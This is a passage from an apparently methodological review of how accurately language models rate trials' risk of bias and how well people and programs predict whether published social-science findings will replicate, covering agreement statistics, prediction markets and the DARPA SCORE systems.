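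A likely reason the last figure is so far above the rest is that all 97 trials came from a single Cochrane review, on community health workers and mental health. The trials probably had similar strengths and weaknesses, and one team had rated them all by the same conventions. Even GPT-3.5 did well on them, which suggests that the set was easy. The review was published in 2023, so GPT-5 may also have been trained on its ratings. Gandhi and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for a near miss such as "some concerns" instead of "high", but that cannot explain the gap.

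Liang and colleagues also checked whether the trial reports supported what GPT-5 wrote. For each answer, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages. GPT-5 itself then judged whether they supported the answer and its explanation, and found that they did for about 64% of answers. Some of the other 36% were not made up, since the supported share rose when the search returned more passages, and an answer of "no information" may have no passage that could support it. But an overseer would often have trouble tracing GPT-5's answers back to the trial report, even when the final rating was right.

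None of these studies tested the models that were strongest at the end of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more recent models with a published score, matched experts on about 68% of domain ratings in Huang and colleagues' LogiMed-RoB benchmark. The older figures probably understate what current models can do, given the gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Comparing a model with a constant answer

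Percentage agreement means little unless we know how common each rating was. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had o3-mini-high rate 29 trials with RoB 2, and they merged "some concerns" and "high" into one category. The model matched Cochrane reviewers on 74.5% of domain ratings, which Lai, Lin and Liu call moderate accuracy. But the reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains "low", so a tool that always answered "low" would have matched 78.6%.

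The same thing happened outside clinical trials. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of health and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Two reviewers rated the risk of bias in eight domains per study as "low", "probably low", "probably high" or "high", and settled their differences. The model received the passages the reviewers had picked out. It matched their consensus rating exactly 64.5% of the time. The consensus was "low" in 924 of 1,007 cases (92%).

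The right-hand column below shows how often a tool would have matched the human ratings if it had always given the most common one. The figures are calculated from the human ratings published in each paper.

| Test | Model's agreement | Commonest rating every time |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues, overall RoB 1 rating | 50.7% | 70.7% ("high") |
| Gandhi and colleagues, overall RoB 2 rating, original reviewers | 36% | 56% ("low") |
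| Lai, Lin and Liu, RoB 2 domains in two categories | 74.5% | 78.6% ("low") |
| Adam and colleagues, exact match | 64.5% | 91.8% ("low") |

Always giving the same answer is more accurate in all four comparisons, though it cannot distinguish good studies from bad ones. An accuracy figure like 75% is therefore not evidence of skill by itself.

### One set of ratings, three verdicts

Adam and colleagues reported several agreement statistics for the same ratings, and the results differed widely. GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.199, which they class as poor. Its Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.882, which is usually labelled almost perfect.

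Two features of the data produce the gap. First, most of the mismatches were small, typically "probably low" where the reviewers said "low". The study used quadratic weights, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance, and an answer one step away on a four-point scale gets 1 − (1/3)², or 89%, of full credit. This made the model's weighted agreement high. Second, nearly all the human ratings were "low", which lowers kappa much more than Gwet's coefficient, even though kappa gives the same partial credit.

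The human figures show that neither kappa nor AC2 is very informative alone. Before they settled their differences, the two reviewers had a kappa of 0.138 and an AC2 of 0.964 with each other. Measured by kappa, the model agreed with the consensus better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but its agreement was lower by AC2 and much lower by exact matches (64.5% against 81.2%).

The model's ratings of the studies with problems are a better guide to whether to rely on it. The consensus ratings were "probably high" for 25 domains and "high" for none. GPT-5-mini rated 15 of those 25 on the high side of the scale. It also gave high-side ratings to roughly 75 domains that were on the low side in the consensus, so only about one in six of its high-side ratings matched the consensus.

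Observational studies of treatments have their own rating tool, ROBINS-I, and language models do poorly on it too. Hasan, Saadi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on it in *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews*, and Gandhi and colleagues give the agreement as 61%. In a later comparison by Saadi, Fleti and colleagues (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT each rated 171 studies twice. The human ratings were a cleaner standard than usual, because the researchers kept only studies on which two human teams had given the same domain ratings. They also scored a model only where its two ratings matched. Even so, Gemini agreed with the humans on 40% of overall ratings and GPT on 23%. Depending on the domain, Claude repeated its rating 80 to 98% of the time but matched the humans on only 14 to 69%. An overseer can therefore infer very little about whether a model is right from its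 consistency.

Their chance-corrected figures may be unreliable. They report 40% agreement for Gemini but a Gwet's AC1 of 0.672. AC1 is unweighted, so correcting for chance cannot raise the value above 0.40. Either the calculation gave partial credit for near misses or the figure is wrong.

### Where the ratings diverge

When models and reviewers disagree about risk of bias, it is usually because they interpret the same information differently. Lai, Lin and Liu examined 74 disagreements. In 55 of them, the model had found the same key points as the reviewers but interpreted them differently. In the other 19, the model and the reviewers had taken different information from the paper, so better search within the paper would fix only about a quarter of the disagreements.

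With RoB 2 and similar tools, AI models usually rate trials more harshly than human reviewers do. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the consensus in 32.6% of ratings and more lenient in 2.9%. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, o3 rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for the new panel and 12% for the original reviewers. Rose and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more lenient than reviewers with RoB 1, but it had only the methods sections and did not have access to many of the problems that reviewers had found elsewhere.

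Much of the harshness comes from missing information. Adam and colleagues attribute about 40% of the conflicts in their study to the model marking a study down for unreported information. Reviewers tended to assume that unreported methods were acceptable. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Cochrane reviewer who made this assumption openly. The trial report never mentioned concealing the assignment, but the reviewer reasoned that an experienced investigator had run the trial and that the details had probably been left out to save words. A model told to rely only on the text cannot reason that way, and it is not obvious that it should, although the reviewer may well have been right about that trial.

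Other disagreements arise because the model did not have the relevant documents. To rate selective reporting, a reviewer compares the paper with the trial's protocol or registry entry. All four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve public protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. In Nagao and Kawakita's test, GPT-5 matched reviewers on only about half the ratings in this domain, compared with 69 to 80% in the other four domains. But better access may not improve the overall rating much. When Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the reviewers' rating for this domain wherever the protocol was missing, o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05, because o3 still found enough other faults to rate the trials harshly.

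Models' ratings also change when the same assessment is repeated. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated the RoB 2 ratings in new sessions, the kappa between each model's new and earlier ratings was between 0.34 and 0.52. Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times on every item and got five identical ratings for only 62% of items. Using the majority rating barely changed the model's agreement with the reviewers.

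### What accuracy means against a noisy standard

Nyrhi and colleagues put typical human agreement on RoB 2 at a kappa of 0.15 to 0.20, and conclude that their models, at 0.06 to 0.13, perform close to humans. Whether this is reassuring depends on what such low agreement between humans means.

A simplified case helps. Suppose half of all trials deserve "high" and half "low", and every rater errs at a fixed rate, equally often in both directions and independently of the others. For two raters with error rates a and b,

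kappa = (1 − 2a) × (1 − 2b)

Two reviewers who are each wrong about 30% of trials would have a kappa of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is what Minozzi and colleagues found for RoB 2. A machine that was right about every trial would score 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 against one of these reviewers. A machine that scored 0.13 against the same reviewer would be wrong about 34% of trials, slightly more than the reviewers.

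Real ratings differ from this in important ways. RoB 2 has three categories, and published ratings are usually a consensus of two people, which should make them less noisy than one person's. Errors are also not independent. If reviewers share a mistaken convention and a model has learned it, they will agree on the wrong rating. A perfect appraiser would still look mediocre when compared with ratings this noisy.

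The human figure of 0.15 to 0.20 is also at the low end. Sahu (2026) notes in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* that Minozzi and colleagues' kappas for individual domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, so agreement in some domains was even lower. Reviewers who train together or settle their criteria beforehand agree much more closely. In Huang, Lai and colleagues' study, the three reviewers' agreement on the overall rating was 0.57 for the 20 trials they rated for the effect of being assigned a treatment, and 0.89 for the 20 they rated for the effect of using it as instructed. Agreement among members of Gandhi and colleagues' panel was 0.56.

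Gandhi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing people and a model, o3, on the same 50 trials. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.36 between the panel and the original reviewers, 0.23 between o3 and the panel, and 0.14 between o3 and the original reviewers. So o3 agreed less with each human group than the two groups agreed with each other, though with 50 trials the margins of error overlap. Across all six ratings, however, the median kappa was higher between o3 and the panel (0.33) than between the two human groups (0.28).

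Their published ratings also show that an overseer could conclude little from a single "high" rating. For 24 of the 50 trials, at least one of the three appraisers rated the overall risk high, but all three did so for only 3 trials. Of the 6 trials that the original reviewers rated high risk, the panel flagged 5 and o3 flagged 3.

Some disagreements are clearly due to flaws in the human ratings used as the standard. Minozzi and colleagues (2022) found that many published reviews using RoB 2 had rated whole studies, although the tool applies to one result at a time. In Gandhi and colleagues' data, the original reviewers of one trial rated a domain high risk and the whole trial low risk, which RoB 2 allows only with a justification. Lai, Lin and Liu found what they took to be a typing error in a Cochrane review's ratings. Correcting it lowered the model's score in one domain on one of its two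 runs, because the model's rating had happened to match the error.

Adam and colleagues had a subject expert re-examine the 85 cases in which GPT-5-mini and the reviewers gave ratings on opposite sides of the scale. After reading both justifications, the expert sided with the reviewers in 40 cases and with the model in 26, and chose a rating in between in 19. Although the expert knew which justification was the model's, the result suggests that a sizeable minority of the model's apparent errors were defensible, and that its score of one correct warning in six understates its accuracy.

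A simpler tool might make human reviewers' ratings more consistent. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, tested four language models on ROBUST-RCT, which has six core items. The preprint of their study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 between human reviewers before they reached consensus, well above the 0.16 that Minozzi and colleagues found for RoB 2. The models' AC2 against that consensus was 0.46 to 0.69. Higher agreement is an improvement only if the simpler tool still catches the flaws that matter, which agreement figures do not measure.

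### Whether the ratings track the truth

All these studies compare ratings with other ratings. Researchers can also test ratings against trial results, by checking whether trials with worse ratings report larger benefits than similar trials with better ones. Rose and colleagues cite research showing that trials that reviewers judged to have inadequate randomisation tend to report exaggerated effects. This is good evidence that judgments about randomisation are informative. It is weaker support for the overall rating, which may be "high" because of another domain. Because the finding is an average over many trials, it also cannot show that any particular result is wrong.

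Noisy ratings also make flawed trials' exaggeration of benefits look smaller than it is. Suppose flawed trials overstate a benefit by 20 percentage points and sound trials do not overstate it at all. When the reviewers from the earlier example, who are wrong about 30% of trials, rate trials "high", 70% of those trials are flawed, so the average overstatement is 14 points. Of the trials they rate "low", 30% are flawed, and the average is 6 points. The measured gap is therefore 8 points instead of 20.

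Researchers could therefore test a model without assuming that human ratings are right. They could have people and the model rate the same large set of trials, then compare how well each set of ratings separates exaggerated results from sound ones. The comparison would indicate whether the model's harsher ratings are an improvement on the reviewers' ratings or a defect. None of the agreement studies above made this comparison, so they don't show whether a model that disagrees with reviewers is more or less accurate than they are.

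### Ratings that a person checks

Few researchers propose letting a model rate trials alone. Nyrhi and colleagues suggest using one to sort trials for human attention or as a supervised second assessor, and Adam and colleagues suggest using one to flag ratings for people to recheck. For these uses, the relevant measure is the accuracy of the person and the model together.

In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of automated RoB 1 ratings. They trained a small open-weight model, Gemma 2 9B, on 4,321 existing ratings and tested it on 161 ratings from 24 new trials. Two clinicians, working separately, each chose the relevant passage from the trial's paper, read the model's rating, supporting quotation and explanation, then kept or changed the rating.

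The trained model got 73 to 74% of ratings right before anyone checked them, compared with 52 to 60% for the same model without the training. Answering "low" every time would have been right 68% of the time. After two clinicians checked the model's ratings, accuracy rose to 82.0% for one and 84.5% for the other, and neither changed a correct rating to an incorrect one.

The clinicians also corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes, 13 of 42 for one and 18 of 43 for the other. The two experts who built the reference standard had agreed on 149 of the 161 ratings (93%) before discussing their differences, so the checked ratings fell short of what experienced reviewers could manage. Because no clinician worked without the model, the study cannot show whether the model's suggestions made their ratings worse or they would have made the same mistakes alone.

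A control group would answer that, and *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) describes a randomised trial that had one. The trial compared ratings made with help from RobotReviewer, the older trained classifier, with ratings made by people alone. It took place within real health reviews and tested whether assistance made the ratings less accurate or the work less efficient. None of the language-model studies above randomised people to work with or without the model.

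Some claims about saved time have a similar gap, because they leave out the time a person would need to check the result. In Huang, Lai and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial and human reviewers took 31.5. Lai, Ge and colleagues reported about a minute per trial for their models. Li, Chen and colleagues did include checking time, and their clinicians took 19 to 20 minutes per trial, compared with 40 to 45 for the experts who built the reference standard. That comparison probably overstates the saving, because the experts had a more demanding job and could consult protocols and registries.

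Across the 24 trials, one clinician spent 330 minutes choosing passages, 73 minutes running the model, and 52 minutes checking its answers, which is about two minutes of checking per trial. A model that found the passages itself could save most of this time. But the clinician would then check each rating without having searched the paper for evidence, and would be less likely to notice something the model had missed.

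## Predicting replication with groups of people

Unlike a risk-of-bias rating, which judges how researchers ran a study, a replication forecast predicts what would happen if someone ran it again. Since 2012, researchers have collected these forecasts from groups of people, mostly for findings in psychology and economics. Some teams have forecasters bet against one another, and others have them discuss each finding and then estimate how likely it is to replicate.

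### How a replication market works

In a replication market, people trade shares whose value depends on whether a finding replicates. A "yes" share pays 1 token if the finding replicates and nothing if it fails, and a "no" share does the reverse. Someone who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects a "yes" share to pay 0.70 on average, so they have reason to buy it at 0.55 but not at 0.80. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so one can read the closing price of a "yes" share as the group's estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate.

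A market with 50 traders and dozens of findings would often have nobody on the other side of a trade. Organisers therefore use a program called a market maker, which always offers both kinds of share and sets their prices by a formula. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q1 "yes" shares and q2 "no" shares, the rule computes

C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The price of the next "yes" share is e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)), and the two prices always add up to 1.

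If b = 100 and nobody has traded yet, C is 100 × ln(2) = 69.3 and both prices are 0.50. When a trader buys 50 "yes" shares, C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4, so the shares cost 28.1 tokens, and the "yes" price moves to 0.62. If the finding replicates, the trader receives 50 tokens and gains 21.9; otherwise the trader loses 28.1. Buying 50 shares is right for someone who thinks the true chance is 62%, because each of them costs less than 0.62 and the next would cost more. A second trader who thinks the chance is only 50% would now expect to profit by buying "no" shares at 0.38, which moves the price back.

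The number b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to 0.51. The number b also limits the organisers' loss, to 69.3 tokens per finding in the original example. They accept that loss as the cost of getting people to reveal what they think.

The price is only an approximate probability. Traders who have spent all their money can't correct a price that still looks wrong to them. Traders who dislike risk also stop buying early. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which each participant had $50 to trade with over two weeks.

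Bets also need an outcome to settle them, and nobody will ever try to replicate most published findings. This was a serious obstacle for SCORE, the DARPA programme, which wanted forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that the Replication Markets team expected direct replications of only about 100 claims. Both kinds of share would pay nothing if nobody tried to replicate the claim. This need not distort prices, because if every claim has the same small chance of selection, all shares lose value in the same proportion. Since traders forfeited unspent points, they still did best by buying the shares they thought most underpriced.

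The team also ran surveys before each round of trading and gave cash prizes to the people who seemed most accurate. It could not wait years for the replications, so it used surrogate scoring, which estimates each person's accuracy from other participants' answers.

### Structured group discussion

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, uses discussion instead of betting. Its procedure is called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested it at a two-day workshop on 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, went through these steps for each claim:

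1. Each person privately reads a summary of the claim and its key statistics, with the paper to hand. They enter a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that it will replicate, and write down their reasons. This takes about 15 minutes.
2. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and discusses them with a facilitator for another 15 minutes or so.
3. Each person privately enters new estimates.
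4. A formula combines the new best estimates into one probability. The simplest formula is the average.

Participants don't have to agree, which makes it harder for one confident person to decide the result. Asking for a lowest and highest estimate is meant to curb overconfidence.

The average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims, or 84%. Discussion moved 254 of the 625 individual estimates closer to the outcome and 121 further away, and left 250 unchanged. The 84% may overstate the method's accuracy, though, because the claims came from well-known replication projects with published results. Wintle and colleagues excluded ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked anyone who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion. But 18 of the 25 participants had some experience of replication studies, and they may have half-remembered results without realising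 it.

A group of five spends half an hour on each claim, so each forecast takes two and a half person-hours. The project still went on to cover 4,000 claims, according to *repliCATS-SCORE* (Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which also lists 38 formulas for the final step.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Replication markets were first added to large replication projects. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the first four projects that included them, covering 103 findings in psychology, experimental economics and other social sciences. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting replication, final market prices were right for 73% of the findings, and the average answer in a survey of the same people was right for 66%. That difference could easily be due to chance. Traders were too optimistic, since the average price implied that 63% of the findings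 would replicate and only 49% did.

Only 3 of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while about a third of those priced above 0.50 failed to replicate. An overseer could therefore trust a low price from these markets more than a high one. Gordon and colleagues point out that some of the replications were too small to detect a weaker effect, so a few of the findings that failed to replicate may have been real effects that the traders had judged correctly.

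SCORE was much larger, but it produced few outcomes to score the forecasts against. Both teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares these forecasts with 37 replications that had high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Each team's forecasts came in several versions, with a median AUC of 0.76 for both teams, where 0.5 is guessing. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science quotes 76% and 78%, but these are for each team's best-performing version. The medians are a fairer guide, because nobody could have known beforehand which version would do best.

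Chandrashekar and colleagues found weaker results for 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision-making that students and early-career researchers at the University of Hong Kong tried to replicate. Sixteen (57%) replicated, while market prices implied a rate of 70% and the survey 65%. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for prices and 0.26 for survey answers. Each method was right about 18 findings (64%), only two more than someone who predicted success every time. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. A forecaster who knew only the overall replication rate would have scored 0.245, so the survey added almost nothing beyond that.

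Researchers can also use a market to choose which studies to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments. They told the traders that they would try to replicate the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with 4 of the bottom 12. This is a good result, but testing mostly experiments from the two ends of the price range makes a market look more accurate, because it leaves out most of the findings that traders were unsure about.

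### How little the outcomes can settle

All these tests are small. The intervals below show the range of true accuracy reasonably compatible with the number of correct forecasts in each test.

| Test | Method | Replications | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Markets | 103 | 73% | 64–80% |
| Wintle and colleagues | IDEA groups | 25 | 84% | 65–94% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | Markets | 28 | 64% | 46–79% |
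| Mody and colleagues | Markets | 37 | 73% | 57–85% |
| Mody and colleagues | IDEA groups | 37 | 68% | 51–80% |

All the intervals in the table overlap one another, so it gives no good reason to prefer one method. It also doesn't show that the Hong Kong forecasters were worse than the earlier ones. Their correlation of 0.43 has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69, which includes the 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues found. The study's two rounds had correlations of 0.08 and 0.56. Chandrashekar and colleagues think chance may explain the gap.

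The AUC of 0.76 is just as uncertain. If about half of SCORE's 37 claims replicated, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.92. Mody and colleagues report much narrower ranges alongside their medians (0.72 to 0.82 for Replication Markets), but these appear to describe how much the result varies between versions of the forecasts, not how much it would change with another 37 claims.

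There is better evidence that the forecasts are informative at all. Together, the three sets of market forecasts in the table were correct in about 120 of 168 cases (71%), which would be very unlikely by guessing.

The record also comes mostly from close replications of social science experiments and surveys. Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, cite two cases where forecasters did badly on other kinds of research. Markets and surveys were both right only half the time about whether established theories would hold in a new context. Experts who forecast replications of five cancer studies in mice, none of which replicated, were right about statistical significance in only 30% of cases.

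### Beginners and experienced forecasters

If judging a finding takes expertise, people with more expertise should make better forecasts. Marcoci and colleagues tested this with 100 claims from social and behavioural preprints about the COVID-19 pandemic. They compared 98 people with research experience, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, with 88 undergraduates at a US university. All participants used the IDEA protocol. Other researchers then completed 29 replications with enough statistical power, and 19 succeeded.

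The main measure of accuracy was 1 minus the gap between the estimate and the outcome. Beginners averaged 0.58 and experienced participants 0.57, a difference that was not significant. Beginners' estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 69% of cases, compared with 61% for experienced participants. That difference was just significant, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard of statistical power.

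Neither group showed much skill, so this result does not show that expertise is useless. Someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The groups' estimates correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants), and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Beginners were also a little more optimistic, which helps when two-thirds of the claims replicate. The experienced participants knew more about research methods, but hardly any could have been experts on topics as varied as humour in Italy during lockdown and the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults.

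After discussion, beginners changed their estimates by about 5 percentage points more than experienced participants did, and more often in the right direction. They also became more confident. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that beginners had more to learn from one another, or that experienced participants were more attached to their usual rules of thumb.

Good forecasters are also hard to identify in advance. In Wintle and colleagues' workshop, people who scored higher on a quiz about statistics and research methods made somewhat better forecasts after discussion. Marcoci and colleagues found no such relationship using a similar quiz.

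### What the forecasters seem to rely on

Much of what forecasters know may come from the paper's p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Journals conventionally count anything below 0.05 as significant. A result just under 0.05 is what one would expect from luck, or from a researcher who tried several analyses and reported the best. In Gordon and colleagues' pooled data, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

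Gordon and colleagues' regression figures imply that 34 of the 46 findings in the first group replicated, as did 16 of the 57 in the second. A rule that predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 34 + 41 = 75 of the 103 findings, or 73%, the same as the markets. Market prices still carried some extra information about each finding's chance of replicating, since they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the two p-value groups did (0.46).

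The Replication Markets team used this knowledge to set starting prices. According to Gordon's thesis, a claim's market would open at 0.80 if its p-value was 0.001 or less, at 0.40 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 0.30 if it was higher. The accuracy of a final price may therefore be partly due to its starting price. The team also ran a market on the COVID-19 claims, and Marcoci and colleagues report its prices before and after trading. The starting prices, based on p-values alone, were right for 76% of the 29 replicated claims, and the final prices were right for 69%. This difference of two claims is too small to show that trading made the prices less accurate, but there is no sign that it made them more accurate.

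People without research training seem to use the same kind of information when they have it. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD judged whether 27 findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also learned how strong the original evidence was. The 59% suggests that plausibility alone helps predict replication, but only a little.

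Wintle and colleagues looked for other cues in their participants' written reasons. More accurate participants gave a wider variety of reasons, and more often mentioned the size of the effect and the reputation of the field or journal. The study had only 25 participants and many possible reasons to compare, so these patterns need follow-up before anyone relies on them.

A field's reputation can also mislead forecasters. Before SCORE's replications, forecasters expected economics to have the highest replication rate, and psychology and education the lowest, according to Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020). They also expected findings in their own field to replicate more often than those in other fields. But in SCORE, no field did consistently better than the rest.

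A forecaster can use all these cues without checking the paper's data, code or reasoning, so a high forecast does not mean that anyone has looked for errors. An overseer who sees only a price of 0.35 cannot tell what worried the traders. The repliCATS forecasts are more useful in this respect because they come with written reasons that the overseer can compare with the paper.

### The standard for machines

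Human forecasts are the natural benchmark for an automated forecaster. People have forecast the results of more than 200 replications, usually before anyone knew them, so most forecasters could not have been remembering the answers. Their forecasts are also what a machine would replace. At the pace of the repliCATS workshop, one group would need 7,500 working hours to forecast 3,000 claims. An equally accurate program would make it feasible to screen a whole literature, while a less accurate one would save money but lead to worse decisions. A program could also work with people instead of replacing them. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti et al., 2026) tested markets in which algorithms trade alongside people.

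A fair comparison needs people and machines to forecast the same claims. Replication rates and difficulty vary so much between sets that a machine with 75% accuracy on one set may be worse than people with 65% on another. The Center for Open Science found that whether the best models in its recent forecasting competition matched or beat earlier efforts depended on the comparison set. Even a large improvement would be hard to confirm with the replications available. Reliably distinguishing 73% accuracy from 68% on separate sets of claims would take about 1,300 replications in each set. Using the same claims for both would reduce that number, but 37 would still be far too few.

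The comparison should also include the p-value rule, which is free to use and has been about as accurate as the markets at predicting which findings will replicate. A language model could therefore match the accuracy of human forecasters by reading the p-value alone, without understanding anything else about the study.

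## Predicting replication with statistical and language models

Computer programs can predict whether a finding will replicate from many of the cues that people use, and they cost little to run on thousands of papers. The first programs, from 2019 and 2020, looked about as accurate as prediction markets. Later programs did much worse on claims whose outcomes were still secret, and the most recent ones have made up only part of the difference.

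### From a paper to a probability

A forecasting program uses information about a claim to estimate the probability that the claim will replicate. Most use the sample size, effect size and p-value. Some also use the paper's wording, and some use facts about its authors, journal, funding and citations.

The Center for Open Science ran the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition, in 2025 and 2026, and gave teams more statistical detail for some claims than for others. One claim in the first round was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. For this claim, teams received an effect size, a p-value of 0.006 and the sentence that reported the result. That sentence gave only "p < .05", which leaves open whether the result was borderline. For another claim, about the economy and negative portrayals of the European Union, teams received no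 effect size and knew only that the p-value was below 0.001.

A p-value alone can support a fairly good forecast of whether a finding will replicate. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) convert a p-value into a probability of replication. They first use the test statistics of published studies to estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. They then work out which of those effects could have produced the p-value, and how often a replication of each would succeed.

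Suppose 80% of the studies in a field test tiny effects, which reach significance only 7% of the time, and 20% test larger effects, which reach it 80% of the time. A study of a larger effect is about twice as likely as a study of a tiny one to produce a p-value of 0.05. But there are four times as many studies of tiny effects, so the probability that a result with p = 0.05 reflects a larger effect is only about 34%. The chance that a replication of the same size succeeds is then

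0.34 × 0.80 + 0.66 × 0.07 = 0.32

A study of a larger effect is more than 40 times as likely to produce a p-value of 0.001. Given that p-value, the probability of a larger effect rises to 92% and the chance of replication rises to 74%.

Vu and Faridani's estimates of the chance of replication at p = 0.05 are lower than in this example: 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. At p = 0.01, the estimates are 40%, 37% and 23%. Actual replications succeed more often, mainly because most use larger samples than the original study.

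After adjusting for those larger samples, Vu and Faridani compared their forecasts with market prices for 70 findings. The Brier score was 0.216 for the formula and 0.220 for the markets. That gap is too small to matter, and the formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226) but worse on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments (0.217 against 0.190). They built the formula without using any replication outcomes, so there is little reason to use a program that trains on outcomes and also reads the paper unless it does better.

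### The first results

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on the results of earlier replication projects. The models' AUC was 0.77 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. In a preregistered test on a new project, the AUC was 0.73 and 71% of the forecasts were right.

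The informative inputs were simple: sample size, effect size, and whether the claim was a main effect or an interaction. "Reminders make people save more" is a main effect, while "reminders work better on the young than on the old" is an interaction. Detecting an interaction usually takes a much larger sample, so a significant one is more likely to be a fluke.

The new project was a better test than cross-validation because its studies came from a different source, but it had only 21 of them. The models predicted 15 of the outcomes correctly, while predicting success every time would have been correct for 13. By a standard formula, the 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.51 to 0.95, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

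In 2020, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi instead trained a model on the text of papers. Software turned the words into numbers that reflect the contexts they usually appear in, and a classifier learned which patterns went with successful replication. In an early version, presented at the Metascience 2019 conference, they trained the model on 96 replicated studies and tested it on 317 others. They reported an AUC of up to 0.78, and that the model predicted replication better than a paper's statistics or individual reviewers did and as well as prediction markets. A later text-based model estimated replication rates for more than 14,000 psychology papers, but almost none of those papers have replications to check the estimates against.

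### Three systems in SCORE

SCORE, the DARPA programme, gave the idea a harder test. According to Zimmer (2026), writing in the *New York Times*, the DARPA manager who conceived it wanted something like a credit score for scientific findings. Three teams built systems to produce one:

- Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market in which all the traders are programs.
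- MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, uses a knowledge graph, which is a database of claims and the links between them. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Scoring Scientific Research* lists its other sources as details extracted from articles, networks of co-authors and citations, and social media.
- A+ came from the company TwoSix Technologies.

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems' forecasts had roughly the same spread as experts' forecasts but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. Such a system can look plausible to an overseer, because its scores are neither all high nor all low, but be useless for deciding which of two papers to trust.

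One likely reason is that the systems learned mainly from people's opinions. SCORE had human forecasts for 3,000 papers but far fewer replications, so the teams designed their systems to predict what experts would say. This can be reasonable because a model can average out individual experts' random errors, but information is lost at each step. Suppose a program's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with people's forecasts, people's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the outcomes, and the program has no other information about the outcomes. Its forecasts would then correlate with the outcomes at about 0.25. With 37 claims, the number in SCORE's main test of human forecasts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be distinguishable from zero, so the test would probably fail to detect the program's skill.

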